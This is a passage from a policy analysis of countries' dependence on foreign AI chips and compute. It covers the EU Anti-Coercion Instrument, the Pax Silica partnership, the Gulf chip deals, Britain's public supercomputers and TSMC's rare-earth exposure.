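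A country that controls a chokepoint in the chip supply chain may still get better treatment without threatening to use it. The AI Diffusion Rule put the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which all hold such chokepoints, among its favoured partners. This is only weak evidence, because the rule also favoured New Zealand, which doesn't hold one.

The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, gives EU countries a legal way to retaliate together. It applies when a foreign government restricts trade or investment, or threatens to, to make the EU or a member state change a particular decision. The Commission normally has up to four months to examine a case. EU governments then have about eight weeks to decide whether coercion has occurred. A finding of coercion needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 members, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. If talks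 fail, the EU can impose tariffs, restrict exports and services, limit investment or exclude companies from public contracts.

The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument suits cases where a supplier wants a concession. It is poorly suited to cases where a government withholds chips for security reasons, because that government may demand nothing. It also takes longer to use than a supplier needs to cut off cloud access. In January 2026, President Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his plan to acquire Greenland. France's president called for using the instrument, but Trump dropped the threat within days and the EU never triggered it. Financial markets had fallen and NATO had begun talks on Greenland by then, so it is unclear how much the instrument influenced his decision.

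### Pax Silica and the Gulf deals

Most dependent countries have tried to secure their supply by building closer ties with the United States, which launched Pax Silica, a partnership on AI supply chains, in December 2025. By June 2026 it had 24 members, according to Prokerala's *AI security* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, called it a "two-way street" and listed projects such as a $50 million aid package for a logistics platform in Panama.

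Joining Pax Silica does not guarantee a supply of chips. *Pax Silica*, by Spain's Elcano Royal Institute, describes the founding declaration as a non-binding statement of intent that introduces no new semiconductor policies. ORF America's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* urges Washington to offer its partners money and commitments, such as a 20-year contract to buy minerals from a new plant. In November 2026 ten countries signed a further declaration in San Francisco on protecting sensitive technology. It sets up five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Britain, Japan and South Korea are among the signatories listed in Combs's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026), but the Netherlands and Taiwan are not.

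The Gulf states negotiated for chips. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and Reuters reported a preliminary plan for up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42. Six months later, the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each for G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain, or about 80,000 H100 equivalents per company. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that the Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China in return.

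The Emirati deal offers some protection that a declaration does not. American companies will use much of the campus, so Washington would hurt them by cutting off chips to the campus. But their presence also makes it easier for Washington to control who uses the computers.

Such promises have a poor record under pressure. India's access was restricted in January 2025 but faced no special limit in May, and India joined Pax Silica during its AI summit in February 2026 (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The June 2026 directive then cut off India and every other Pax Silica member from Anthropic's best models. Washington at first made no exception for allies, but two weeks later it exempted some trusted partners from the rules for one of the models.

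Woodward and Rogoyski compare the problem with satellite navigation. The United States could deny GPS to others in a crisis, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. EU governments approved Galileo in 2002, and it offered its first services in 2016. A country that stops trusting a promise of chips would face a similar wait for a replacement, and chip technology changes much faster than satellite navigation.

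Countries can also pool compute, which is a more modest kind of alliance. The EU and its partners share supercomputers through a joint body, EuroHPC. Its JUPITER machine in Germany cost about €500 million and has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, each roughly equal to an H100 in arithmetic speed. Few small countries could justify buying such a machine alone. Pooling protects members against losing one site or one country's funding, but an embargo on Nvidia chips would affect them all. Members would also need to agree in advance on who gets priority in an emergency.

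### The United Kingdom

Britain has strong universities, a large AI industry and a close alliance with the United States, but no plant that can make advanced AI chips. Its largest public AI computer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened fully in July 2025. It cost £225 million and has 5,448 GH200 chips, whose combined computing power is equal to about 0.01% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2026.

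That small machine would still be useful in a cut-off. Kimi K3, an open Chinese model released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each parameter takes half a byte, the model needs 1.4 terabytes of memory. A GH200 in Isambard-AI has 96 gigabytes of fast memory, so about 15 chips could hold the model, or perhaps 24 with room for users' requests:

5,448 ÷ 24 ≈ 227 copies

Each copy of a model could serve many people at once, so Isambard-AI could support important government work if foreign models became unavailable. It could also repeat DeepSeek's V3 training run in about three weeks, but it could not train a model that competes with the leading ones.

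The government plans to spend up to £2 billion on public compute by 2030 and to expand its AI research machines twentyfold, to 420 "AI exaflops". Isambard-AI provides about 21, so the target is roughly:

420 ÷ 21 × 5,448 ≈ 109,000 H100e

Private plans are larger. In September 2025 Nvidia announced that its partners would install up to 120,000 Blackwell chips in Britain, equal to about 270,000 H100e. Many of these would serve American companies such as Microsoft. In July 2025 Britain's competition authority found that Amazon and Microsoft each held 30–40% of the country's cloud market. Losing access to American cloud services would therefore do more immediate harm than a halt in chip shipments.

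Those investments accompanied a technology agreement with the United States. Washington suspended the agreement in December 2025, three months after signing it, reportedly because of disputes over food standards and Britain's tax on digital companies. The suspension did not stop chip shipments, but it showed that Washington was willing to tie technology cooperation to unrelated trade demands.

Britain has some strengths of its own. Arm, based in Cambridge, designs the processor cores that work beside Nvidia's GPUs in many servers. In 2022 Arm reportedly decided not to sell its most powerful designs to Alibaba because it expected Britain and the United States to refuse licences. Britain would find it much harder to withhold Arm's designs from the United States, because Arm's majority owner is Japan's SoftBank and many of its engineers and customers are American. The government has also promised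 up to £100 million to buy AI chips from British start-ups that meet a performance standard. This could create a second designer, but the start-ups would probably still need TSMC or Samsung to make the chips.

Britain's public plans are reasonable for research and essential services but offer much less protection to companies that rent American compute. Contracts with several providers and tested backups on open models would probably help those companies sooner than another supercomputer would.

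### TSMC and Chinese rare earths

TSMC's own dependence on rare earths shows that a vulnerability can lie deep in the supply chain. In October 2026 Reuters reported that the company had asked suppliers whether its factory automation equipment could use motors without rare earths. Newtalk's *路透：台積電探尋稀土零組件替代方案 防中國管制衝擊* (2026), which relays the report, cites three industry executives briefed by TSMC. One said the company feared supply disruptions from China, and two said the talks were at an early stage and had not led to wide adoption.

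Rare-earth magnets make motors small and powerful. Motors without them are often larger or heavier for the same force, so engineers may have to redesign the machines that use them. If China stopped exports, TSMC's installed motors would keep working. As with AI chips, repairs and expansion would be affected first. TSMC can afford substitutes, but it depends on equipment makers to develop them and must test every change before using it on a production line.

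### Is mutual dependence safer?

Some economists and political scientists think countries should accept dependence because replacing it costs too much. In 2021 Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' lobby, estimated that fully self-sufficient regional supply chains would require at least $1 trillion in extra investment and raise chip prices by 35–65%. The lobby's members benefit from open trade, but the programs above give little reason to think the estimate is far too high. Pham and Scholten argue that shared production discourages war, so a country that replaces its foreign suppliers may also remove a reason to avoid war.

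A country need not make everything itself, because even a modest alternative reduces what a supplier can demand. South Korea, for example, replaced some Japanese chemicals after 2019 and continued to trade with Japan.

Mutual dependence is also safe only if both sides would suffer about equally quickly. China's controls on magnet exports closed an American car plant within weeks, while a ban on AI chips takes a year or more to do serious harm. Britain or India could threaten to stop buying American AI, which would reduce American companies' revenue, but the June 2026 directive showed that Washington will sometimes accept such losses.

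The objection is strongest against national chip plants, which cost tens of billions of dollars and still need foreign machines and materials. It hardly applies to spare parts, reserve capacity or saved copies of open models. A country can get all of these while still trading with its suppliers, and they would help after a fire or an earthquake as well as in an embargo.
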